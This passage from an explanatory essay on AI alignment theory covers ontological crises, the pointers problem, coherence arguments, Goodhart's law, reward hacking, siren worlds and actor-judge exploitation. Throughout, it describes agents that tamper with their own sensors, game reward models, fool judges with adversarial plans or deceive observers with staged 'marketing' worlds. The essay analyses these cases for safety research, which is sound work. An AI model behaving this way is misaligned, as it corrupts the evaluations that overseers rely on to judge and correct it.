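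A utility function based on observations avoids the crisis, since a thermometer reading remains a thermometer reading under any theory of physics. De Blanc rejects this option because builders care about the agent's effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate a signal that is only a proxy for those effects. He instead uses a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one. If u is the utility function on the old states, a new state s has utility u(φ(s)).

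To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other as accurately as possible when predicting movements and observations. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five. A hill-climbing search found several local optima. In the best result from ten runs, the new right-hand end corresponded to the old one, and the new middle position was split about evenly between the two old middle positions. Under this mapping, the agent should still go to the right-hand end, which is surely correct.

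De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, since both models have ends. Physicists had to be more inventive with temperature, which they now define by how a system's entropy changes with its energy. This definition works in quantum physics and agrees with ordinary thermometers. They could do this because they already knew what they wanted the concept for. A utility function that refers to a variable called "average atomic motion" doesn't contain that knowledge.

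### The pointers problem

People's values raise the same difficulty. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth observes that people care about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, meaning parts of a person's model of the world that the person can't observe directly. But people want the things themselves to go well, not just to believe that they are going well. Someone with a missing friend wants the friend to be alive, even if they will never find out.

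The inputs to a person's values are defined inside that person's model of the world, yet the values are supposed to be about the world outside it. Suppose the owner wants the bedroom at 20°C for the sake of a grandmother's ghost, who feels the cold. The owner wants the ghost to be comfortable, not just to believe that she is. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do about this. Wentworth says that asking whether such values are "actually satisfied" is a type error, like asking for the square root of a street.

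An AI that adopted the owner's model would heat the room for the ghost and share all of the owner's mistaken predictions. If it used its own, more accurate model, the utility function's input for the ghost would be undefined. Watching the owner's behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, because a person may care about the happiness of strangers their choices will never affect, and no choice would reveal that. If the AI asks the owner to rank pictures of possible worlds, it may learn only what the owner notices in pictures, which is an instance of the general problem of judges that a candidate can fool.

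Wentworth thinks some pointers do have a target. An alien with a very different model would probably still notice trees, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Temperature passes this test easily, since a thermometer in one corner of a room predicts the readings in the other corners fairly well. That is a large part of why ordinary thermostats cause so little trouble, though it also helps that they can't move a lamp to heat their own sensors. Nobody has yet shown that "comfortable" or "happy" passes the test as cleanly.

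### Every behaviour maximises something

So far, restricting the input to observations or a model has changed which behaviour scores highest. But for any behaviour, there is a utility function over unrestricted histories that it maximises.

Take any fixed policy π, a rule that gives an action for every possible history so far. Define a utility function like this:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives at that point, and 0 otherwise

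An agent that follows π produces a history with a utility of 1, whatever the environment does. No history has a higher utility, so π is optimal. Any policy that has some chance of departing from π has an expected utility below 1. Dewey used this construction to show that every agent can be written as a maximiser of a utility function over its interaction history.

For example, a room machine with a broken heater maximises the utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it does nothing and 0 to all others, and so does a brick. A machine that heats the room to 20°C on weekdays and floods it on Sundays maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it does that. So we can't predict anything about what a machine will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function over histories.

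One could object that these utility functions are absurd because u merely contains a copy of π, and that is a good reason to prefer short ones. Writing down a random-looking policy over long histories takes an enormous table, and its utility function needs the same table, whereas "minutes at 20°C" takes a few words. But preferring short utility functions also restricts u, and the claim that something maximises utility doesn't include that restriction.

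### Rohin Shah and the coherence arguments

This result matters because of a well-known argument about advanced AI. Suppose the room machine will pay a penny to move from 20°C to 21°C, another to move to 22°C, and a third to return to 20°C. It is then back at its starting temperature and has lost three pennies. No utility function over temperatures fits these choices, because it would need u(21) > u(20), u(22) > u(21) and u(20) > u(22). "Coherence arguments" generalise from cases like this to the conclusion that a capable agent would avoid such waste and would therefore look like a maximiser of expected utility. Many readers also inferred that the agent would pursue goals in the world, and perhaps resist anyone who got in the way.

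Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this last step doesn't follow. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* states the objection as two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is directed at a goal. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that is highest when it twitches exactly as it does. Even the machine that pays to go in circles is coherent if its utility function is over histories and ranks going in circles highest. Shah thought people might well build goal-directed AI, but that the case for expecting this had to rest on facts about people and training, not on the mathematics alone.

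The best reply to the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function is *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), by Wentworth and David Lorell. They accept that this is true if utility can be about anything, but answer that coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff". In their theorem, the utility function u depends only on the state of the world at one final time, and the world has no randomness.

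In the room, suppose the possible temperatures are 18, 19 and 20°C, each reachable from the others within an hour, and utility depends only on the temperature at midnight. Consider a machine that always keeps whatever temperature it finds. Starting from 18, it could have reached 20 but stayed, so if it is optimal, u(18) must be at least u(20). Starting from 20, it also stayed, so u(20) must be at least u(18). The same is true of every other pair, so all three utilities must be equal, and the machine is optimal only if utility is indifferent between midnight temperatures. An ordinary thermostat set to 20 also maximises a utility function that prefers 20. In general, a policy fits only the indifferent utility function if its conflicting choices link all the final states in this way. Otherwise, some other utility function fits it too.

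The theorem is correct, but it depends on restricting u to the final state. Wentworth and Lorell note that if u may also reward what happens at earlier steps, every policy is again optimal for some non-trivial utility. Much the same happens if the machine keeps a log and the log counts as part of the final state, because two midnights at 20°C with different logs are then different states. The theorem also doesn't cover uncertainty about the current state, which every real agent has.

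So Shah's logical point stands, and "it maximises utility" predicts behaviour only once someone specifies what the utility is a function of. The claim rules out the machine that keeps whatever it finds if the utility is over midnight temperatures, and predicts the lamp if the utility is over readings. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so pressure to become coherent will change what it does. This is persuasive for a machine that already has preferences about temperature and wastes pennies, but less so for one whose preferences are about its own actions. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, arguing that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy worse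 than an available alternative.

The strongest reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes is how companies train them. When companies grade results, such as whether a program works, training selects against running in circles, even if some utility function over histories might favour it. But the grade usually depends on a record of the result, so a system trained this way could end up aiming at the record instead, like the machine that warms its thermometer.

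## Why can a larger search space give a worse result?

One extra route was enough to send the driver through a pedestrian street. Designers usually test a score on the candidates they can think of, but a maximiser searches all of X. Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, sets out the resulting mistake step by step. Let S be the set of candidates the designer has considered, and let x₁ be the one among them with the highest score. The designer sees that

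- U(x₁) ≥ U(x) for every x in S
- V(x₁) is high

and concludes that a maximiser of U will choose x₁ or something just as good. But X also contains candidates outside S, and one of them, x₂, may have

U(x₂) > U(x₁), with V(x₂) far below V(x₁)

The maximiser then prefers x₂, which is an unforeseen maximum. The designer can make this mistake without misjudging a single candidate in S.

Yudkowsky's main example is a proposal from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing what it observes. Someone who learns the law of gravity can replace long tables of planetary positions with a short formula, so Schmidhuber expected such an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested during questions that it would instead build a device that encrypts long runs of ones or zeros and then reveals the key. A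 gigabyte of well-encrypted zeros looks random, so storing it takes about eight billion bits. Once the AI has the key, it can store the same data in a few thousand bits. It can repeat this as fast as the device runs, and no programme of scientific research could produce compression gains at that rate.

The other standard example is an AI that maximises the number of smiles, which goes back to an early suggestion by Hibbard. If U counts anything shaped like a smiling face, and not just the happy people the designer pictures, an AI with M grams of matter can make M/m faces of m grams each. Halving the mass of each face doubles the score, so the highest-scoring outcome is a huge number of faces, each as small as it can be while still counting as a face.

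"Edge instantiation" is Yudkowsky's name for the claim that the highest-scoring candidate tends to lie at an extreme edge of X. A designer who bans faces smaller than a millimetre will get faces exactly a millimetre wide. There are exceptions, since some scores peak in the middle of X. *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema*, a LessWrong post, makes the bolder claim that hardly any short function is maximised by a world containing human civilisation. In the comments, the author accepted that many functions have global maxima no AI could reach, and that the risk depends on whether the AI can bring about bad outcomes that score highly. This version is more useful because it concerns X, which designers can partly control.

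A bad candidate can be very rare and still win. Suppose one candidate in a million is harmful but outscores every ordinary one. A search of 1,000 random candidates has a 0.1% chance of including a harmful one. For a million candidates the chance is 63%, and for ten million it is 99.995%. Testing can miss the problem for the same reason. If a system has few options during development and many more afterwards, its good behaviour during development shows only that U works on those few options.

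But why would a candidate that scores unusually well on U be bad on V, if U and V mostly agree?

### Picking the luckiest estimate

One reason is that the option with the highest estimate among many has usually been overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines what happens when people estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With ten projects, it is 1.54. A manager who always picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore, on average, get less than the estimate promised.

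Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this holds in general. Let w be the candidate with the highest estimate U, and let b be the one that is truly best. Then

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b)

The first step holds because V(b) is at least V(w), and the second because U(w) is at least U(b). If the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages 0, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

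Errors shared by all the estimates do less damage than independent ones. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for one oil field, all based on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every plan looks too good, but their ranking may not change. In their simplest case, two equally good options each get an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but 50% of the time if they are identical, in which case the average disappointment is 0.

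None of this makes a larger search harmful. Suppose U = V + error, where V and the error are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. The expected results for the winner are:

| Candidates | Winner's U | Winner's V | V of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

On average, half of the winning score U is true value V and half is error, because V and the error have the same variance. The gap between U and V grows with the size of the search, so anyone who trusts the score will be more disappointed after a larger search. But the winner among a million candidates is still much better than the winner among ten.

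Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are worth. Here, this halves every score, which corrects the manager's expectations but doesn't change the winner. It can change the winner when some estimates are more reliable than others. For instance, a candidate with a U of 3 and an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected V of 1.5. A candidate with a U of only 2 has an expected V of 1.6 if careful testing has reduced the standard deviation of its error to 0.5, so it is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities, and that it often isn't clear where they would come from.

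### When the errors have heavy tails

Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when people optimise a measure. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that the name now covers several distinct failures in which more optimisation becomes either useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case "weak" and the harmful case "strong". They prove that the case that occurs depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

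Height has a light tail, so if two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers have a combined fortune of a billion pounds, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. A score is the sum of V and an error. When both have light tails, as in the table above, a very high score usually means that both are high. When only the error has a heavy tail, a very high score usually means a huge error and an ordinary V.

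In mathematical terms, an error has a heavy tail if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

so that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V is standard normal again, but the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice. In rounded figures, the results are now:

| Candidates | Typical winning U | Expected V at that score |
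|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.04 |

As the search grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but its V falls back towards 0, the average for a random candidate. So the search of ten candidates gives a better result than the search of a million.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns for a search that accepts any candidate scoring above some threshold. If V and the error are independent and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than V's, the expected V of an accepted candidate returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, expected V rises without limit. A finite X always has a largest error, so for real systems the result depends on how the errors behave over the range the search can reach.

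The word "catastrophic" is misleading here. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post about the same result, objected that the theorem describes an outcome no worse than not optimising at all, which is very different from an AI using people's atoms for something else. That seems right, though an average candidate can still be useless, like the average random text or chemical.

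Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of the rewards from two reward models, which score the answers in best-of-N sampling. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, including one model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model. This is fairly reassuring because it suggests that the errors have light tails too, although the researchers could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible inputs. But earlier experiments had found that optimising hard against small reward models lowers the true quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of V.

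### When bad candidates get the largest errors

Light tails protect much less when the error depends on V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and U is exact for every candidate with a V above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre candidates in between, U has an error with a standard deviation of 2. Only about one candidate in a billion has a V of 6 or more, whereas mediocre candidates with an error of 5 or 6 are fairly common, so nearly all the candidates with a U of 6 are mediocre. As the threshold on U rises, the winner's V tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because candidates at the top of the mediocre range need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold. The winner's V still stops improving, however large the search becomes.

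Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case where more searching leads to the worst possible result. V is never negative and averages 1, and candidates with lower V tend to have larger errors. With one choice of parameters (η = 1 and b = 3), candidates that score above m have an expected V of about 1/m² when m is large, or about 0.0025 for scores above 20 and 0.0001 for scores above 100. In this family of examples, V falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, so the shape of the tail alone isn't enough to determine whether a search is safe.

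They also study the case where V and the error are jointly normal but correlated. If a is the variance of V, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, then for a high threshold m,

expected V ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When V varies more than the error does, this is always positive, so a higher score still means a better candidate. The paper calls this "benign" because V keeps rising even though U and V are almost uncorrelated among the very top candidates. If the error varies more than V, this can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, V falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of U. But U and V are then negatively correlated among ordinary candidates too, so a designer who checked a small random sample would notice. The dangerous errors are those that start to behave differently at scores higher than anyone has tested.

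It is easy to imagine a person or a model making such errors when judging persuasive texts, because a text that deceives the judge can score higher than an honest one even though it is worse.

### Variables that the score leaves out

A larger search space can give a worse result even if U contains no random errors. Suppose a manager has 100 hours to divide between two jobs, with a hours for the first and b for the second. The score is U = a, but both jobs matter, so V is the square root of ab. If there is an upper limit on a, the maximiser always sets a to that limit.

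| Limit on a | Maximiser's choice | V |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | a = 20, b = 80 | 40 |
| 50 | a = 50, b = 50 | 50 |
| 60 | a = 60, b = 40 | 49 |
| 90 | a = 90, b = 10 | 30 |
| 99 | a = 99, b = 1 | 10 |
| 100 | a = 100, b = 0 | 0 |

Each row has a larger X than the one above it. Raising the limit from 20 to 50 helps because the first job was getting too little time. Every further increase makes V worse, and with no limit V is 0.

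Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes an online discussion in which Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described this pattern. Russell wrote that if a system optimises a function of n variables and the score depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result can be very bad. The size of a smiling face is one such variable. U doesn't include it, but smaller faces leave matter for more of them, so the maximiser makes them as small as it can.

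*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the idea into a theorem. In its model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and V rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The score rises with some attributes but leaves out at least one.

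Their first result is that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is scored, and get a higher score.

A state with missing attributes at their floors isn't necessarily terrible, so their second result specifies when it is. For every level v, the set of affordable states with V of at least v must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is unaffordable or bad. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete score, any missing attribute and any level v, full optimisation ends with V no higher than v when that attribute's floor is low enough. One form of diminishing returns, where the value gained per unit of resources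 falls towards zero as an attribute grows, meets the condition.

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, V is highest with 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, V rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes go into the score.

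Neth, a philosopher, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In one of his examples, two attributes, x and y, must be at least 0 and satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. V is x + y, but the score is x alone. The maximiser raises x to about 4.25 and lowers y to 0, so V ends at about 4.25. If the world starts at x = y = 3, V falls from 6, but if it starts at x = y = 2, V rises from 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimising the score does harm. The theorem guarantees harm only when the attributes' floor is low enough, and a floor of 0 is too high in this example.

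Neth also shows that the condition excludes cases it should cover. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, V has a lower bound and the sets in the theorem are no longer compact. Yet maximising x can still lead from a good state to a much worse one. He prefers to ask whether the best achievable states all have some missing attribute above its floor. If they do, maximising the score can't lead to any of them. This seems a better test of whether maximising misses the optimum, but whether people end up worse off still depends on how good things were to begin with.

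### Plans that the score and the user rank differently

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a particular kind of incomplete score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what any score would need in order to be safe to improve, and their answer depends directly on the search space. The candidates are policies, and each policy's U and V are its expected totals of two different rewards. A pair U and V is "hackable" on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

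U(π) > U(π′) and V(π) < V(π′)

If no such pair exists, a higher U never comes with a lower V.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with each clean room worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving one room out of the score never reverses a comparison between two outcomes. If the score counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite.

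That assumes the robot has only eight plans, one for each combination of rooms. Suppose it can also choose plans that clean a room with some probability, and the score counts the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning only the attic has U = 1 and V = 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with 90% probability has U = 0.9 and V = 1.9. The score now ranks these two plans in the wrong order, although neither U nor V has changed. Adding plans can create such reversals but cannot remove them.

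Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for practically any score once the policies form a continuous range. If the set of policies contains an open region, meaning that a policy's probabilities can change slightly in every direction without leaving the set, then any score that is unhackable and not constant must rank all the policies exactly as V does. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so U and V each rise in one fixed direction as those frequencies change. Unless the two directions are exactly the same, some small change within the open region raises U and lowers V. Considering only policies that already score nearly as high as possible doesn't help, because that smaller set also contains an open region.

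A finite set of policies may not contain the one that small step would reach. Skalse and colleagues give a proof that every finite set has an unhackable score that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from V. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in the proof. The guarantee fails if the policies all lie on one line, such as policies that clean the attic with probability 0, 0.5 and 1. Any score that isn't constant ranks those three either in that order or in reverse, so a score that disagrees with V must completely reverse V's ranking.

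For a finite set, the theorem proves that some suitable score exists, but the designer's score may not be it. A finite set can also be very large, such as the 10^143 texts of 100 characters. U has to order 28 pairs correctly in a set of eight plans, and about 500 billion in a set of a million.

However, hackability is a weak condition. One reversed pair of policies is enough to meet it, even if the difference is tiny or the maximiser would never choose either policy. In the cleaning example, the highest-scoring plans still clean the attic and the bedroom whether or not chance is allowed, so V is at least 2. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that it doesn't show that hacking will happen.

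*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to mistakes in prediction. An agent may value the right results but misjudge what its plans will lead to, and so score those plans wrongly. The paper calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true order of two policies. When the set of policies contains an open region, exploitability is again essentially unavoidable unless the model's ranking is trivial or fully correct. The earlier guarantee for finite sets does not carry over, because a policy's value depends on the model's predictions in a more complicated way than on the rewards. The paper does find a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan if it is to avoid reversals above a chosen size.

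### How much would a safe score have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed score for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about V.

They define a catastrophe by comparison with an agent that knows nothing. A humanoid robot with random settings falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes. In their model, the danger comes from competence, because a clumsy agent can't reach the catastrophic outcomes.

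Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the score must contain about V:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated score. The 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer has to identify about a million of them before at least one is likely to be achievable.

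In an invented example where the threshold is 0.5, the unrelated score achieves about 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. That is less than a third of a megabyte, and companies already collect far more than that in human ratings. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying one safe outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of such outcomes. For D to be close to a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare.

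The theorem also assumes that nothing can be learned about the value of one outcome from the value of another. But people's values for different outcomes are related. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in the next. A second version of the theorem lets the designer group similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that 1/p could still be very large. But this version still allows no learning from one group to another, and much of the purpose of training a model of human preferences is to learn in this way. So their result describes precisely when specifying a safe score would be hopeless, but the case that the real world meets those conditions is weak.

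They also prove that limited optimisation can do better than an agent that knows nothing, even when the score contains very little information about V. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The manager with 100 hours is a simple example of the same idea, since a limit of 50 is better than 20 or 100.

### When more candidates do no harm

A new candidate makes the result worse only if it displaces the old winner and has a lower V. This can't happen if U and V agree on every candidate. For example, someone looking for a factor of a large number can safely add a billion more candidates, because dividing the number by a candidate checks everything they want from it.

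Designers can also make a score safe for a larger X by holding constant the things it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the missing attributes stay at their starting values, and the score reflects V accurately for the rest, every gain in U is a gain in V. For example, if the manager's second job is guaranteed its 40 hours, raising a from 10 to 60 raises V from 20 to 49. However, it is hard to list everything that has to stay fixed.

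Their other remedy is for the designer to update the score at regular intervals, so that it rewards the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. V is then sure to improve for a while, provided that the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer updates the score. In the manager's case, this would mean rewarding the second job once the first had received enough time.

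This suggests enlarging X gradually and checking the winner's V at each stage. If the trouble comes from a neglected variable, these checks have a good chance of catching it in time. When the limit rises from 60 to 90 hours, for example, V falls from 49 to 30, so the decline is visible well before V reaches 0. Rare bad candidates give no such warning, because if one candidate in a million is a disaster that outscores everything else, the winners of searches over 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates will almost certainly look better each time.

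## Can a judge safely score every possible plan?

Checking the winner's V as a search grows requires someone who can recognise a good result. The designer could have that person judge every candidate, or use a learned model as Barnett suggested, and take the verdict as U. Nobody would then have to list cases such as liver damage, pedestrian streets and burning furniture.

This works well enough for comparing three routes. It is much less clear what happens when X contains every plan an AI could carry out, or every future it could bring about, and the maximiser returns whichever one the judge scores highest.

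### Siren worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a thought experiment in which an evil AI designs future worlds, each with a list of steps that would bring it about. People inspect the designs, and if they approve of one, the steps work exactly as described. The AI can't lie about the steps or act in any other way, so it can only cause harm through its choice of worlds.

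The inspectors have what Armstrong calls inspection criteria, which include their values, the statistics they would ask for, the places they would look first and the tricks they would try if something seemed wrong. These criteria are far simpler than a universe, so the AI can make everything the inspectors will look at wonderful and fill the rest with misery. Armstrong calls the result a siren world. In his example, the world looks complicated and slightly wrong at first. The longer the inspectors study it, the more they feel they are learning about what makes a life good, and every doubt they raise ends up giving them another reason to approve.

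Many different worlds can look the same to the inspectors. Suppose a world takes n bits to describe, and the inspectors' complete record of what they saw takes k bits. There are 2^n worlds but at most 2^k records, so an average of at least 2^(n−k) worlds share each record. If the record fills a gigabyte (8 × 10^9 bits) and the world takes 10^20 bits, then n − k is almost exactly 10^20, so nearly everything about the world can vary without changing what the inspectors see.

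That doesn't prove that a terrible world shares the best record, but if X contains every possible arrangement of matter, it would be surprising if none did. The argument is weaker if X contains only worlds that could plausibly develop from the present one, because widespread misery usually leaves evidence where people look.

The worlds the evil AI would have designed are in X even without the AI, so a search through all of X reaches them whether or not anyone meant it to. Armstrong used the AI only to show that such worlds exist.

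Armstrong considers the reply that there may be many more worlds that look wonderful because they are, since a siren world needs both its horrors and the machinery to hide them. He therefore adds a second kind, the marketing world, which needn't hide anything terrible. Everything in it serves to impress the inspectors, and it may be bad in all the ways that don't affect their impression.

Armstrong compares two superintelligences that compete for the higher score from an outside observer. One looks after independent people who really are happy. The other has puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The one with puppets will probably win, because happy people don't spend their time proving to the observer that they are happy.

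Adding checks changes which world ranks highest but doesn't remove the problem. If one program reads a summary of each world, a second program examines those that pass, and a person reviews the ones that remain, the top candidate will be the one that does best at getting past all three checks.

### How rare would the sirens have to be?

One of Armstrong's remedies is to search less. In the comments, he supposed that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. The maximiser draws some worlds at random and returns the one with the highest score. If the sample contains a siren or marketing world, the maximiser returns it. Otherwise, it returns an acceptable world if the sample contains one.

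| Worlds drawn | Expected acceptable worlds | Expected sirens | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^90 | 10^−10 | 10^−30 | Neither |
| 10^102 | 100 | 10^−18 | Acceptable |
| 10^110 | 10^10 | 10^−10 | Acceptable |
| 10^125 | 10^25 | 100,000 | Siren |

A sample of 10^110 worlds contains about ten billion acceptable ones and almost surely no siren. A search of all of X covers both, so it returns the siren, which scores highest.

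The table applies only to blind sampling. No machine could draw 10^110 worlds, so a real search has to steer towards candidates that the judge scores highly, and it may find a siren long before its 10^120th try.

A reader asked where the proportions came from, and why drawing fewer worlds should help when it doesn't change the ratio of sirens to acceptable worlds. Armstrong answered that the aim is a sample with an acceptable world and no sirens, rather than a better ratio, because a single siren is enough to win.

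He is right about that, but whether such a sample is likely depends heavily on the ratio in X. Suppose acceptable worlds are r times as common as sirens, and a sample contains m sirens on average. The chance that it has at least one acceptable world and no siren is

(1 − e^(−rm)) × e^(−m)

which is highest when rm = ln(r + 1). With the best possible sample size, the chances are:

| r | Best chance of success |
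|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With Armstrong's figures, r is 10^20, which almost guarantees success. He thinks sirens are rare because they have to meet very specific criteria. That is plausible, but it doesn't provide a value for r, which is needed to choose the sample size.

The same reader's second objection was that the judge's favourite need not be any worse than a typical acceptable world. If verdicts and V were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the favourite would on average be as good as one picked at random. Someone else in the thread gave the best answer, pointing out that a world gets harder to improve as it gets better, while exploiting a flaw in the judge stays about as hard. Past some point, deception is the easier way to raise the verdict. It lowers V if it uses up things that would have made the world good, as when puppets replace people.

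The reader also noticed that the meaning of "random" may matter. If the sample comes from futures that are likely to happen, it already favours worlds that people would choose to build. The sampling then reflects human values, so less depends on the judge.

### Two children

Armstrong's inspectors compare finished worlds. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) applies a similar argument to an agent that chooses its own plans. An adversarial input is one that a person or a search process selected because it makes a system go wrong. In the essay's main example, the designers want an AI to make a lot of diamonds. The AI has an actor, which proposes plans, and a judge, which predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce.

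Suppose the designers succeed, and the actor aims only for a high verdict. It can get one by making diamonds or by finding a plan that the judge badly overrates, and it will choose whichever scores higher. The actor can do this without tampering with the judge, unlike the room machine, which warmed its thermometer with a lamp. The judge can be a mathematical function that works exactly as built.

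Alex Turner and Garrett Baker illustrate this with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can choose what he will care about. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well, while "evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well.

For a while, the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans more highly if he spends time near the gym. So he works a little less and hangs around the gym a little more. When he becomes much smarter, he works out the exact procedure behind her ratings. He finds that if he draws certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns 10 million. A good day's work used to get an 8 or a 9, so he now has no reason to do any schoolwork.

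Working hard is a fairly simple goal. Turner and Baker argue that the problem would be just as bad if the goal were petting dogs or planting flowers, because a plan that confuses the judge can get a high score whatever the judge is supposed to be scoring. Yudkowsky's worry in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is different, because it is about the complexity of human values. Turner and Baker also list tic-tac-toe, which seems wrong if the plans are just moves on a board, since a perfect judge of those is easy to write. The example makes sense only if a plan for winning can include things that happen away from the board.

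One of the essay's readers doubted that open-ended tasks make a judge easier to fool, at least when the judge only reads plans inside the agent's head. Turner replied that more can happen in an open-ended task, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A position in a computer game is unlikely to upset a human judge so much that they write down an absurd number, but a real-world plan could do so by drawing on that person's particular fears.

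One proposal for a more careful judge is to have people spend 5,000 simulated years thinking about each plan before scoring it. Turner and Baker expect that some sequence of actions would impair those people and make them return a huge score. Wei Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan, and would return an error if he still felt unsafe. This precaution seems sensible, but Turner answered that it fails unless the whole procedure is perfectly robust, and there are a great many plans to try against it.

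Turner estimated a chance of about 95% that nobody will train a judge that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the judge is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, not calculations. The reasoning is that checking a plan is usually easier than inventing it, but not when the inventor knows how the checker works and has designed the plan to get past it.

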